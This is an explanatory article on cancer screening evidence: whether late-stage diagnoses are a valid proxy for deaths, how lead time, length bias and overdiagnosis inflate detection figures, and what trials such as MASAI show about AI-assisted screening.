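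Dai and colleagues (2024) analysed 33 trials, including many of the same ones, and found the evidence for the proxy compelling. In the largest review, *Late-Stage Outcomes as Surrogates for Mortality in Cancer Screening Trials*, Rebolj, Brentnall and colleagues (2025) found a correlation of 0.69 (0.47 to 0.84) across 57 trials. The correlation was 0.91 for lung cancer, 0.79 for breast cancer and 0.58 for bowel cancer. They judged the proxy promising, but not reliable enough to replace deaths as the outcome measured for all cancers.

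Rebolj and colleagues trace the disagreement partly to definitions. The IARC team tried to count stage III and above as late-stage for every cancer. In breast screening trials, few cancers are that advanced at diagnosis, and much of the benefit probably came from preventing stage II cancers. The two earlier teams counted those as late-stage too and found stronger support for the proxy. Dai and colleagues also used the latest available death counts, while the IARC team used earlier ones. When the IARC team used later counts, its results moved closer to those of Dai and colleagues. The teams also weighted trials differently, and the two earlier teams based their conclusions on the central estimates rather than the intervals. Some of the disagreement comes from different judgements about how high a correlation has to be.

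The trial that stood out in the largest review screened people at high risk of liver cancer in Qidong, China. Late-stage diagnoses fell by 46 percent, but deaths did not fall (a ratio of 1.01). Fewer than 10 percent of patients in either group survived two years, so earlier diagnosis made little difference. Leaving out this trial raises the overall correlation from 0.69 to 0.78.

The correlation also depends on how researchers count late-stage cancers. It fell to 0.30 when Rebolj and colleagues used the proportion of cancers diagnosed late instead of the number of people diagnosed late. Screening can lower this proportion just by adding harmless early cancers to the total, so the researchers advise against using the proportion in any trial.

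They also tested how well the proxy forecast deaths. In 56 of 61 comparisons, the estimated effect on deaths fell inside the 95 percent interval for the effect on late-stage cancer. That count makes the proxy look more accurate than it is, because small trials have intervals so wide that almost any estimate would fall inside them. Only 14 of the 57 trials reported late-stage cancers after screening had ended but before the main count of deaths, which is when a proxy would be most useful.

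### How chance produces a correlation

Analysts who don't correct for sampling error can find a relationship between a treatment's effects on a proxy and on the real benefit when there is none. Long, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *Bias in Meta‐Analytic Modeling of Surrogate Endpoints in Cancer Screening Trials*, simulated sets of ten trials with 20,000 people in each group. Screening had no effect on late-stage cancer or deaths in these trials, so they contained no information about whether late-stage cancer is a good proxy for deaths. Yet in 94 percent of the sets, a standard regression found a statistically significant relationship between the estimated effects on the two outcomes.

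The cause is the shared error described above. In some trials, the screened group has fewer late-stage cancers than the comparison group by chance. Late-stage cancers kill more often than early ones, so the screened group also has fewer deaths. In other trials, the comparison group has fewer of both by chance, and together the points form a rising slope. Long and colleagues prove that the errors are positively correlated whenever late-stage cancer is deadlier than early-stage cancer in both groups, a condition that almost always holds.

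In a second simulation, screening lowered late-stage diagnoses by 12.5 percent but saved no lives, yet the regression still showed a significant relationship 86 percent of the time. The problem shrinks when trials are large and the true effect of screening varies between them. When four scenarios were mixed, the false positive rate was 17 percent for groups of 20,000 and 7 percent for groups of 100,000, close to the 5 percent the test allows. Giving more weight to larger trials does not remove the bias.

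The most striking figure in the IARC table, a correlation of 0.99 for ovarian cancer, is weak evidence for the proxy because it rests on only four comparisons. Long and colleagues drew a confidence region around each comparison, and three of the regions were compatible with no effect on deaths. The fourth came from a small trial with 18 deaths in one group and 9 in the other. Long and colleagues conclude that the completed ovarian trials provide little information about the proxy in either direction.

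### A perfect proxy can look worse than a useless one

In *Evaluating the basis for use of advanced stage as a surrogate endpoint*, Sasieni, Brentnall and Duffy (2026) argued that correlation across trials is the wrong test for screening. They simulated trials loosely based on six cancers and compared two extremes.

In the first case, the proxy is perfect because any patient whom screening moves from late to early stage then has the same chance of dying as anyone else with an early cancer. For bowel cancer, the simulation assumes equal numbers of late and early cancers, with death rates of 65 percent for late cancers and 20 percent for early ones. Among 1,000 patients in each group, 850 die in total. If screening moves 15 percent of the late group, or 150 patients, to the early group, deaths fall by 8 percent, to about 783.

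In the second case, the proxy is useless. Screening still moves cancers from late to early stage, but these patients die at the same rate as if they had been diagnosed late.

The table gives the average correlation in each case. The last two columns show the upper end of the 95 percent confidence interval for the ratio of deaths with screening to deaths without it, taken from the fitted line where late-stage cancer has fallen by 15 percent. A value below 1 means the line predicts fewer deaths even at the pessimistic end.

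| Simulated cancer | Correlation, perfect proxy | Correlation, useless proxy | Upper limit, perfect proxy | Upper limit, useless proxy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lung | 0.93 | 0.67 | 0.88 | 1.05 |
| Ovarian | 0.79 | 0.47 | 0.93 | 1.03 |
| Bowel | 0.75 | 0.44 | 0.93 | 1.03 |
| Prostate | 0.70 | 0.17 | 0.91 | 1.03 |
| Liver | 0.60 | 0.58 | 1.03 | 1.04 |
| Breast | 0.58 | 0.32 | 0.94 | 1.03 |
| Prostate, short follow-up | 0.38 | 0.12 | 0.92 | 1.02 |
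| **All combined** | **0.61** | **0.41** | **0.93** | **1.03** |

The average correlation was 0.61 for a perfect proxy and 0.41 for a useless one. The useless proxy for lung cancer scored higher (0.67) than the perfect proxy for breast cancer (0.58). The correlation depends heavily on how much deadlier late-stage cancer is than early-stage cancer, whether or not screening saves anyone. So neither the 0.69 that Rebolj and colleagues found nor the 0.39 for colorectal cancer is enough to establish whether the proxy works.

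The same assumptions help explain why the slopes in the IARC table differ. With a perfect proxy, each one-point reduction in late-stage cancer would lower deaths by about 0.84 points for lung cancer, 0.53 for bowel cancer and 0.5 for breast cancer. We should therefore expect different slopes if the proxy works, but they make it hard to interpret a total that combines many cancers.

The fitted line did better than the correlation. For every cancer except liver, the upper limit was below 1 when the proxy was perfect and above 1 when it was useless. This reading resembles the surrogate threshold effect, since both concern the predicted effect on the outcome. But Sasieni and colleagues use an interval for the average relationship, which is narrower than an interval for the result of one new trial.

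Reading the prediction off the fitted line would also have helped in the second simulation by Long and colleagues, where screening reduced late-stage cancer by 12.5 percent but did not reduce deaths. The slope was misleading, but a fitted line passes through the average of its points, so at 12.5 percent it would correctly predict almost no benefit. The line would not have helped in their first simulation, where screening had no effect in any trial. The average slope was 0.93, so the line would predict that a 15 percent fall in late-stage cancer cuts deaths by about 14 percent. An analyst can trust the line only for effects of a size that past trials really produced.

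Sasieni and colleagues have a stake in the answer. Sasieni is the lead statistician of NHS-Galleri, a large English trial that uses late-stage cancer as its main measure, and a paid adviser to GRAIL, which makes the blood test in that trial. Duffy is a lead statistician on two other trials that use the proxy. But their simulations also weaken the case for the proxy, since they show that a high correlation proves little. A more serious limit is that they tested only the two extremes, while real proxies probably capture part of the benefit.

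### Does one discordant trial disprove a proxy?

The UK Collaborative Trial of Ovarian Cancer Screening (UKCTOCS) is the usual example of late-stage cancer failing as a proxy for deaths. It enrolled about 202,600 women from 2001 to 2005. Some had a yearly blood test, followed by an ultrasound if the result was worrying, some had ultrasound alone, and the rest had no screening. After long follow-up, the researchers found a significant fall in stage IV cancers but no significant fall in deaths, and concluded that late-stage cancer was not a suitable substitute for deaths.

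Sasieni and colleagues reply that this pattern is common even when the proxy is perfect. In their simulations of effective screening, late-stage cancer fell significantly in 76 percent of trials, but deaths fell significantly in only 37 percent. More people receive a late-stage diagnosis than die, and screening affects diagnoses more directly, so many trials will succeed on the proxy and miss a real effect on deaths. The researchers also chose the stage IV comparison after seeing the data.

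The sizes of the effects are more informative than their significance. Figures collected by Rebolj and colleagues show that after about 11 years, women offered the blood test had 17 percent fewer stage III and IV cancers and 15 percent fewer deaths from ovarian cancer. The two reductions are nearly the same, though only the first was significant. The NHS-Galleri design paper, *Cell-Free DNA–Based Multi-Cancer Early Detection Test* (Neal, Johnson and colleagues, 2022), gives reductions of 10.2 and 4.4 percent after a median follow-up of 15 years, neither of them significant. Under the death rates that Sasieni and colleagues assume for ovarian cancer, a perfect proxy that fell by 10.2 percent would predict only a 5.7 percent fall in deaths, which is close to the 4.4 percent observed.

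So UKCTOCS leaves open whether the proxy worked, since its result is compatible with both the predicted effect on deaths and no effect. To count strongly against a proxy, a trial has to estimate the effect on deaths precisely enough to rule out the effect predicted from the proxy. Even the Qidong trial did not do this. If early and late liver cancer kill 85 and 95 percent of patients, as the simulations assume, a 46 percent fall in late-stage cancer should lower deaths by only about 3 percent, which is too little for a trial of 5,581 people to detect. The mistake in such a case would be to expect deaths to fall as much as late-stage diagnoses.

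### What past trials can't settle

A proxy can pass every statistical check and still fail in the next trial. Sasieni and colleagues show this with a deliberately poor proxy, the share of invited people who attend screening. Suppose screening lowers deaths by 20 percent among those who attend, and that people at high and low risk are equally likely to attend. Deaths will then be 10 percent lower in a trial with 50 percent attendance and 16 percent lower in one with 80 percent. Across many large trials, attendance will correlate very strongly with the reduction in deaths, and a line fitted to the results will pass through zero.

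Now suppose a new trial has excellent attendance, but the hospitals can't keep up with the positive results. Patients develop symptoms before they are diagnosed, and screening saves nobody. Attendance predicted the benefit in the earlier trials only because prompt diagnosis followed in all of them. Buyse and colleagues suggested in 2000 that a trial-level R² near 1 indicates that the proxy captures most of the treatment's effect. Attendance would score near 1 across the earlier trials, although it captures only the first of the steps needed for screening to save lives.

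Sasieni and colleagues therefore propose testing each step by which fewer late-stage cancers are supposed to lead to fewer deaths. They suggest seven checks, with tentative thresholds for the first five:

1. Use cancer registries to compare survival after early and late diagnosis. Continue if the share of patients who die of the cancer within five years differs by at least 30 percentage points, or by at least 10 points and a factor of two.
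2. Find out how many deaths begin with a late-stage diagnosis. Continue if it is at least half of those within five years. If it is under a quarter, even preventing every late-stage case would save few lives.
3. Give the screening test to unscreened patients when they are diagnosed, and follow them. Continue if, at each stage, patients whose cancer the test detects die at less than 1.2 times the rate of those whose cancer it misses. Stop if detectable early cancers are as deadly as detectable late ones.
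4. If survival does differ in this way, use both stage and detectability to predict deaths in the randomised trial. Continue if late-stage cancer or predicted deaths show a significant reduction and the other at least points clearly the same way.
5. Once a pilot programme is running, compare survival at each stage between patients diagnosed through screening, patients diagnosed between screens and patients never screened. Continue if the updated model still predicts a worthwhile reduction in deaths.
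6. Measure the time from screening to diagnosis and from diagnosis to treatment.
7. Check that patients diagnosed through screening receive treatment as good as other patients do.

The sixth check would catch the failure in the attendance example. The third matters most for blood tests that look for tumour DNA, because these tests tend to find aggressive cancers, so a patient might be diagnosed early instead of late and still die. Passing all seven checks would not prove that screening saves lives. Sasieni and colleagues acknowledge that the thresholds are arbitrary, and they want trials to keep counting deaths after reporting the proxy.

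NHS-Galleri follows that plan. Its researchers planned to report cancer deaths two years after the main result, according to *The National Health Service–Galleri multicancer screening trial*. The main result, released in September 2026, was that yearly blood tests did not significantly reduce stage III and IV diagnoses across 12 chosen cancers in a trial of about 142,000 people (Levin-Scherz, 2026, *Grail multicancer early detection test*). This makes a large effect on deaths less likely, but it does not test the proxy, because without a clear drop in late-stage cancer, researchers cannot check whether such a drop leads to fewer deaths.

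There are more treatment trials than screening trials, so past results can contribute more to checking a proxy for treatment. A task force of ISPOR, a professional society for health economics, published *Methods for Evaluation of Surrogate Endpoints for Health Technology Assessment Decision Making* in 2026. The report is for agencies that decide which treatments a health system should pay for. The task force, which included Marc Buyse, asks for three kinds of evidence: a plausible biological mechanism, a link between the proxy and the outcome across patients, and a link between treatment effects across trials. For the link across trials, it recommends models that allow for errors in the estimates and for the correlation between them, the correction that Long and colleagues found missing from earlier screening analyses. Where trials are scarce, it suggests borrowing information from related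 treatments or diseases. It found that few submissions to these agencies used such methods, although they were available.

Borrowing evidence from trials of related treatments assumes that a new treatment works in a similar enough way, and data on the old treatments cannot confirm that. Buyse and colleagues raised this problem in their 2008 study of colorectal cancer. All their trials tested conventional chemotherapy, which kills dividing cells. By then, doctors had begun to use antibodies that block the signals tumours need to grow, and a threshold calculated from chemotherapy trials might not apply to these drugs. The researchers recommended repeating the analysis with trials of the new drugs, which meant waiting for data on deaths from those trials.

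## How can finding more disease, or finding it earlier, help no one?

Researchers disagree about whether fewer late-stage cancers mean fewer deaths, but many claims for screening rest on simpler measures: how many cancers a test finds, how early it finds them and how long patients live after diagnosis. All three can improve without anyone living longer, because of lead time, length bias and overdiagnosis. These problems affect any test for people without symptoms, whether a radiologist or an AI system reads the result.

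### Lead time

Suppose a man has a lung cancer that will kill him at 70, whatever his doctors do. He starts coughing at 67, a doctor finds the tumour, and he lives three more years. If a scan had found the same tumour at 63, he would have lived seven years after diagnosis and still died at 70. In a group of such men, the scan would raise five-year survival from 0 to 100 percent, but none would live longer, and each would spend four more years as a cancer patient.

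Those four years are the *lead time*, which *Modelling the impact of Multi Cancer Early Detection tests* (2025) defines as the time between detection by screening and the detection that would have happened without it. Webb, Berg and colleagues (2024) explain in *Considerations for using potential surrogate endpoints in cancer screening trials* that screening lowers deaths only if it improves survival counted from the later of those two dates. This man lives three years from the later date whether or not he is screened. But nobody can observe the later date once a scan has found the cancer, so researchers have to estimate it or use a measure that doesn't start at diagnosis.

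### Length bias

Screening also finds some tumours more easily than others. Suppose 200 people a year develop a tumour. Half the tumours grow fast, and a scan can detect them for only three months before they cause symptoms. The other half grow slowly, and a scan can detect them for four years. Whether doctors found the tumour through a scan or through symptoms, 20 percent of patients with fast tumours and 80 percent of those with slow ones are alive five years after symptoms appear or would have appeared.

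A yearly scan catches every slow tumour but only a quarter of the fast ones, because the rest become detectable and cause symptoms between two scans.

| | Fast tumours | Slow tumours | Alive at five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found by a scan | 25 | 100 | 85 of 125 (68%) |
| Found between scans | 75 | 0 | 15 of 75 (20%) |
| **All patients** | **100** | **100** | **100 of 200 (50%)** |

Patients whose tumours the scan found seem to do more than three times as well as the others. Yet 100 of the 200 would have been alive without any scans. Screening tends to find slow-growing disease, which would have done better anyway. This is called *length bias*. The 75 tumours in the second row are *interval cancers*, which doctors diagnose between a negative screen and the next one due.

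### Overdiagnosis

Some tumours grow too slowly, if at all, to ever cause symptoms or death. Others eventually would, but the patient dies of something else first. Detecting either kind is called *overdiagnosis*, even though the disease is real. According to *Overdiagnosis in Lung Cancer Screening*, overdiagnosis requires a reservoir of such tumours, a test that can detect them, and patients with a substantial risk of dying from other causes.

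Suppose that in a population of one million, 1,000 people a year develop a progressive cancer, and half of them are diagnosed at a late stage. Within five years, 600 die and 400 survive. A screening programme then also finds 2,000 harmless early cancers but changes nothing else.

| | Without screening | With screening |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 1,000 | 3,000 |
| Alive after five years | 400 | 2,400 |
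| **Five-year survival** | **40%** | **80%** |
| Early-stage cancers | 500 | 2,500 |
| Late-stage cancers | 500 | 500 |
| **Share found late** | **50%** | **17%** |
| Deaths per 100 patients | 60 | 20 |
| Late-stage cancers per 100,000 people | 50 | 50 |
| **Deaths per 100,000 people** | **60** | **60** |

Survival doubles and the share of cancers found late falls by two thirds, but the same 600 people die. Screening added 2,000 healthy people to the number of patients, which improved every figure calculated per patient. The rates of death and late-stage cancer in the whole population haven't changed.

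The 2,000 people have good reason to believe that screening saved their lives, and their doctors can't tell them that it didn't. *Do health professionals know about overdiagnosis in screening* points out that nobody can distinguish a harmless cancer from one that would have progressed at the time of diagnosis, so doctors manage them all alike. The patients face surgery, drugs or years of monitoring for a disease that would not have troubled them.

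Overdiagnosis differs from a *false positive*, in which a test raises suspicion of a cancer that isn't there. Further scans or a biopsy usually correct a false positive. In overdiagnosis, a biopsy confirms the cancer, which is real but harmless. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*, report that 50 to 56 percent of American women who have yearly mammograms for ten years get at least one false positive, depending on the type of mammogram. Estimates of overdiagnosis in breast screening vary more, from about 10 percent to more than 50 percent, because doctors can count false positives but can only infer overdiagnosis by comparing groups. A more accurate test can reduce false positives and still find just as many harmless cancers.

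### Thyroid cancer in South Korea

South Korea's national cancer screening programme, launched in 1999, didn't cover thyroid cancer, but cheap ultrasound examinations became widespread. *Decreasing trends in thyroid cancer incidence in South Korea* (Oh, Lim and colleagues, 2021) reports that new diagnoses rose from 6.3 per 100,000 people in 1999 to 63.4 in 2012. There was no matching rise in deaths. *Korea's thyroid-cancer "epidemic"* (Ahn, Kim and Welch, 2014) set off a public debate by attributing the rise in diagnoses to screening and overdiagnosis.

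In *Association between screening and the thyroid cancer "epidemic" in South Korea*, Park, Oh and colleagues (2016) examined the records of 5,796 patients diagnosed in 1999, 2005 or 2008 to find out what kind of tumours accounted for the rise. Tumours smaller than 20 millimetres made up 94 percent of the increase, and the median tumour size fell from 18 to 8 millimetres. A real epidemic of dangerous disease should have killed more people unless treatment had improved just as quickly, and Park and colleagues found no major improvement in treatment. Oh and colleagues also report no significant change in anaplastic thyroid cancer, the deadliest type, between 1999 and 2016.

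The same records show how the wrong denominator can make early detection look successful. The share of thyroid cancers that had already spread to distant parts of the body fell from 5.4 percent in 1999 to 1.3 percent in 2008 because total diagnoses rose more than sixfold, not because fewer people had advanced disease. Multiplying the shares by the totals gives roughly 0.35 distant-stage cancers per 100,000 people in 1999 and 0.53 in 2008.

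Oh and colleagues found that mortality began to decline in 2002 among men and 2004 among women, but it is doubtful that screening was the cause. If early detection were saving lives, distant-stage cancers should have declined before deaths did, but they began to decline only in 2010. *Beyond Overdiagnosis* notes that no randomised trial has confirmed that thyroid screening works. Some benefit remains possible, but it would have to be very small beside a tenfold rise in diagnoses.

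Differences between income groups support the same conclusion. *Income differences in screening, incidence, postoperative complications, and mortality of thyroid cancer* covers 2006 to 2015, when diagnoses more than doubled and then fell by almost half while deaths stayed steady. People with high incomes had more screening, diagnoses and complications from surgery, but people with low incomes had a higher death rate.

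A later Korean study shows how the denominator can mislead in the other direction. *Thyroid cancer-specific mortality during 2005–2018 in Korea, aftermath of the overdiagnosis issue* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2024) calculated thyroid cancer deaths per 1,000 patient-years by year of diagnosis. The rate fell from 1.94 for patients diagnosed in 2005 to 0.76 for those diagnosed in 2013, then rose to 2.70 for 2018, almost the reverse of the trend in the number of diagnoses. Kim and colleagues worry that doctors, wary of overdiagnosis, are now missing dangerous tumours.

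We would expect much of that rise in deaths per patient when fewer harmless cases are counted. The length of follow-up probably contributes too. Follow-up ended in 2019, so patients diagnosed in 2018 were followed for two years at most, and the most aggressive thyroid cancers kill quickly. Kim and colleagues found that the rate of death within one year of diagnosis was similar in 2015 to 2018 and in 2005 to 2011, before the peak. They also report that thyroid cancer deaths in the general population kept falling through the late 2010s. Their worry could still be justified, since the database didn't record how advanced each cancer was, but the rise in deaths per patient is weak evidence for it.

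The harm to patients is much clearer. Of the 434,228 patients in that study, 90 percent had all or part of the thyroid removed. Most people who have this surgery need hormone tablets for life. *What overdiagnosis looks like* (Lumley, 2014) cites insurance data on more than 15,000 Korean patients. Of these, 11 percent were left with underactive parathyroid glands, which control calcium in the blood, and 2 percent with a paralysed vocal cord.

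### Lung cancer, where screening can save lives

Screening appears to cause overdiagnosis even in lung cancer, which kills most of the people who develop symptoms. In two trials of chest X-ray screening, doctors diagnosed more lung cancers in the screened groups, but deaths did not fall. Webb and colleagues add that the proportion of cancers too advanced for surgery fell in both trials, but the number did not. Reporting only the proportion would have made a useless test look effective.

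Screening for the same disease with a better scan does save lives. The US National Lung Screening Trial (NLST) randomly assigned 53,454 current and former heavy smokers, aged 55 to 74, to three annual screens with either low-dose CT or chest X-ray. The CT group had 21 percent fewer late-stage cancers and 20 percent fewer deaths from lung cancer (95 percent confidence interval 7 to 27). Huang, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Effects of low-dose computed tomography on lung cancer screening*, combined nine CT trials and found 17 percent fewer lung cancer deaths. Screening can therefore work despite the biases described above, but those biases are a reason to ask for trials that measure deaths.

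CT screening can overdiagnose too, and estimates of how often vary widely. Fernández‐Sáenz, de la Torre‐Perez and colleagues (2025), in *Screening for lung cancer*, found estimates from −4 to 67 percent in individual studies. A negative estimate means the screened group happened to have fewer cancers. The table also includes an early NLST estimate from a 2015 Chinese review, also called *Screening for Lung Cancer*, and a simulation of US screening from *Population impact of lung cancer screening in the United States*.

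| Evidence on CT screening | Comparison | Cancers overdiagnosed |
|---|---|---|
| NLST, early estimate | Chest X-ray | Up to 18% |
| NLST, about 8 years after the last screen | Chest X-ray | 1% (−6 to 8) |
| Three trials, at least 6 years after the last screen | No screening | 7% (−10 to 24) |
| Earlier review, over 10 years of follow-up | Usual care | 18% |
| Earlier review, 3 to 5 years of follow-up | Control groups | 38% |
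| US simulation | No screening | 3.6% |

Much of the variation in estimates of overdiagnosis comes from when researchers stop counting. If CT finds tumours two years before symptoms, the CT group has about two years' worth of extra diagnoses on the day screening ends, even if every tumour is dangerous. The comparison group catches up over the next two years, and only the excess that remains is overdiagnosis. Yang, Snowsill and colleagues (2018), in *Methods for Evaluation of medical prediction Models, Tests And Biomarkers (MEMTAB)*, found 38 percent more lung cancers with CT in trials with at least five years of follow-up. Fernández‐Sáenz and colleagues required at least six years of follow-up after the last screen and found an excess of 5 percent.

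Length of follow-up can't fully explain the differences between estimates, since the review with more than ten years of follow-up still found 18 percent. The estimates also depend on what CT is compared with. Chest X-rays overdiagnose some cancers too, so the 1 percent from NLST includes only the additional overdiagnosis from CT. Definitions also differ. Some researchers divide the excess cancers by the cancers that screening found, while others divide by all cancers in the screened group, which gives a smaller figure. The US simulation counts people as overdiagnosed if screening found their cancer but they die of something else.

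The screening protocol also affects the result. In NLST and in NELSON, the largest European trial, doctors watched small nodules and took a biopsy only if they grew, a precaution that ordinary clinics may not follow. *Association of Computed Tomographic Screening Promotion With Lung Cancer Overdiagnosis* reports that early-stage lung cancers among women in Taiwan rose more than sixfold after CT screening began there in 2004, with no fall in late-stage ones. This suggests that nearly all the extra cancers were harmless. The comparison was not randomised, but it is a strong reason not to assume that NLST's results apply to other people and clinics.

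The interval for the three trials without X-rays runs from −10 to 24 percent, so they neither prove that CT overdiagnoses anyone nor rule out that it overdiagnoses one patient in five. Even the high early estimate for NLST amounted to 1.38 overdiagnosed cancers for each death prevented, and many smokers might accept that trade.

### Which measures survive these biases

Trials can avoid all three biases by counting deaths from the cancer among everyone randomised. They assign people to groups before anyone has a scan, so extra diagnoses can't enlarge the denominator. Follow-up starts at randomisation in both groups, which removes lead time. The screened group's total includes deaths from interval cancers and from cancers in people who never attended, so screening can't look better just because it tends to find slow-growing tumours. Harmless cancers don't add to the number of deaths unless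 their treatment kills.

That last possibility is real, and a count of cancer deaths can miss the harm if doctors record another cause. A count of deaths from all causes would include it, but lung cancer causes only some of those deaths, so an effect of screening is much harder to detect. Across the CT trials, Huang and colleagues found 5 percent fewer deaths from all causes, with an interval from a 10 percent reduction to no reduction. The harm is probably small compared with the benefit. Fernández‐Sáenz and colleagues estimate about 6 deaths after surgery for overdiagnosed cancers per 100,000 people screened. In NLST, screening prevented one lung cancer death per 320 people screened, or about 310 per 100,000.

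The number of late-stage cancers per person randomised is the next best measure, because harmless early cancers don't affect it. Lead time can still distort the count at first, because the first scan finds some late-stage cancers before they cause symptoms, so they are counted sooner. In NLST, the decline in late-stage cancers appeared only in the second round of screening.

Researchers can instead predict deaths from the stage and date of each diagnosis. Webb and colleagues point out that overdiagnosis then biases the result against screening, because every harmless cancer adds a little to the predicted deaths in the screened group.

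A larger increase in early-stage diagnoses does not reliably mean fewer deaths. In Huang and colleagues' data, CT screening multiplied diagnoses of stage I lung cancer by 3.3 in a Danish trial and by 3.2 in an Italian one. The ratio of lung cancer deaths in the CT group to those in the comparison group was 1.03 in the Danish trial and 0.71 in the Italian one. Both trials were small, and chance could explain the difference. But in the National Lung Screening Trial, which showed a clear reduction in deaths, CT multiplied stage I diagnoses by only 1.3, partly because the comparison group was screened with X-rays.

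### What an AI learns from a label of cancer

Developers usually train an AI to recognise cancer by showing it images that experts have labelled. The most trusted labels come from pathologists, who examine tissue under a microscope. *Beyond Size and Growth* (2025), for example, treats models trained on tissue-confirmed lung cancers as better than models trained without it. Confirmation keeps false positives out of the training data, but not cancers that would never have done harm.

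The dermatologist Adewole Adamson and Gilbert Welch, a co-author of the Korean study, raised this problem in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2019. *Artificial intelligence is prone to overdiagnosis* (Riboldi, 2020) summarises their argument. Patients want to know whether a tumour will cause symptoms or death, which depends on how it behaves over time. A pathologist sees a sample from a single moment and judges whether its cells look like cancer. An AI trained to agree with pathologists learns to make the same judgement, so it too can label harmless tumours as cancer.

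In the population of one million, an AI that matched the pathologists perfectly would label all 3,000 tumours as cancer. It would score 100 percent on sensitivity (the share of cancers it finds) and specificity (the share of healthy cases it clears). Yet two thirds of the patients it identified would gain nothing from the diagnosis. Adamson and Welch also expected AI to worsen this problem, because faster and cheaper readings encourage doctors to order more tests.

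Pathologists don't always agree on the diagnosis, either. In *Discordance, accuracy and reproducibility study of pathologists' diagnosis of melanoma*, eight experts reviewed 792 suspicious skin samples, and all eight agreed on 424 of them. They disagreed especially often about early melanomas, and more intensive screening would find more of these.

In *Retrospective Validation of a Resource-Aware Assistive AI Tool*, a small study of prostate biopsies, two specialists decided which of 150 slides contained cancer. The AI found all 109 cancers, while 11 other pathologists, by consensus, found 107. The two that the pathologists missed were small spots of low-grade cancer, which doctors often monitor instead of treating. The AI's higher sensitivity comes entirely from those two slides, and the study could not show whether finding those cancers would help the patients.

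Adamson and Welch proposed training AI on pathologists' disagreements. A varied panel of pathologists would label each image, and the AI would learn three categories: everyone says cancer, everyone says not cancer, and the panel is split. Doctors could then treat the third group more conservatively. This would make uncertainty visible, but it would address only part of the problem, because a tumour that every pathologist calls cancer can still be harmless, as many of the small thyroid tumours found in Korea probably were.

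Others have suggested changing what the AI predicts. *Guiding principles for the responsible development of artificial intelligence tools for healthcare* criticises tools that predict breast cancer without separating invasive cancer from ductal carcinoma in situ (abnormal cells that are confined to the milk ducts and often never spread), and recommends predicting the risk of each subtype. *Accuracy Is Not Risk* (2026) argues more generally that a correct label is not an estimate of what will happen to the patient. Its example is a patient with chest pain whose most likely diagnosis is benign. Suppose, with invented figures, that the patient has a 90 percent chance of indigestion, which carries no risk of death, and a 10 percent chance of a heart problem that kills one patient in ten. The label "indigestion" is probably right, but it understates the danger, because the patient has a 1 percent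 risk of dying. Similarly, a label of cancer can overstate the danger when the abnormal cells would never have spread.

*Position* (2026) argues that medical AI learns mostly from publications, guidelines, exam questions and clinical notes, and hardly ever from records that link a patient's treatment to what happened afterwards. Training on such records instead of labels would help with many questions, but it can't show which cancers were harmless, because doctors treat nearly all of them. If a patient is alive ten years after surgery, the surgeon may have cured a dangerous tumour or removed a harmless one, and the record looks the same either way. Patients who choose monitoring over treatment provide better evidence, but doctors offer monitoring mainly to those whose tumours already look safe.

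## Has AI-assisted cancer screening improved health, or only detection?

An AI that labels every cancer correctly could still fail to improve anyone's health, so the useful evidence comes from trials that use AI on real patients and track what happens to them. Large randomised trials have now tested AI for reading mammograms, spotting polyps during colonoscopy and interpreting a blood test that looks for many cancers at once. In each case, doctors found more disease with the AI than without it, but no trial has yet reported whether fewer people died.

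### Mammography: the MASAI trial

In standard Swedish screening, two radiologists read each mammogram. The MASAI trial tested whether AI could take over part of that work without causing more cancers to be missed. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard double reading or to AI-supported reading. In the AI group, software sorted the mammograms by risk and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist read the low-risk mammograms, and two read the others.

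Radiologists in the AI group found 29 percent more cancers and had 44 percent less reading to do, according to The ASCO Post's *Randomized Trial Shows AI-Supported Mammography Improves Sensitivity and Lowers Interval Cancer Rate*. Specificity was 98.5 percent in both groups, so the extra detections did not lead to more false alarms.

The main outcome was the number of interval cancers, those that doctors diagnose between screens. This is closer to the target outcome than a count of detections, because most interval cancers are found through symptoms, which harmless tumours don't cause. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) gives the final results as 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it, a ratio of 0.88 (95 percent confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18).

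MASAI was a *non-inferiority* trial, which tests whether a new method is worse than the old one by no more than a margin set in advance. The margin was 20 percent, so the whole confidence interval had to lie below 1.20. Its upper limit was 1.18, so AI-supported reading narrowly passed. Many readers nonetheless took the result as a 12 percent reduction. Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* (2026) announced it as one, and a breast radiologist quoted there called the improvement clinically relevant.

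The upper limit would have had to be below 1.00 to show a reduction. The rates correspond to about 82 interval cancers in one group and 93 in the other. If the two methods were equally good, about 41 percent of such trials would show a gap at least that large by chance.

Kristina Lång, the study's corresponding author, went further and said that AI had led to fewer aggressive or advanced cancers between screens. The AI group did have fewer interval cancers that were invasive (75 against 89), larger than two centimetres or otherwise advanced (38 against 48), or of a type other than luminal A, which has the best outlook (43 against 59). But Gommers and colleagues report these counts only descriptively, and many of the same tumours appear in all three.

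The trial does support the claim it was designed to test. Radiologists did far less reading, and the number of interval cancers was probably similar or lower. A screening programme short of radiologists could adopt the AI for that reason alone, without claiming that it saves lives. It would have to make the value judgement that the trial's margin is acceptable. That margin, 20% more interval cancers, would have meant about 19 more among the 53,000 women in the AI group.

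### How sensitivity can rise without any benefit

The improvement that did reach statistical significance was in sensitivity, which rose from 73.8 to 80.5 percent. Nobody knows how many tumours the women really had, so researchers calculate sensitivity from the cancers that come to light:

sensitivity = cancers found at screening / (cancers found at screening + interval cancers)

Sensitivity therefore rises whenever screening finds more cancers, even if the number of interval cancers stays the same. The published rates imply that screening found about 5.0 cancers per 1,000 women with standard reading and 6.4 with AI. The last column of the table shows the results if every additional cancer had been harmless, so that finding it prevented no interval cancer.

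| Per 1,000 women | Standard reading | AI-supported reading | AI-supported reading if all extra cancers were harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found at screening | 4.96 | 6.40 | 6.40 |
| Interval cancers | 1.76 | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Total | 6.72 | 7.95 | 8.16 |
| **Sensitivity** | **73.8%** | **80.5%** | **78.4%** |

Sensitivity would still have risen by 4.6 points, more than two thirds of the actual increase. Overdiagnosis could therefore account for most of the increase, although the calculation does not show that it did.

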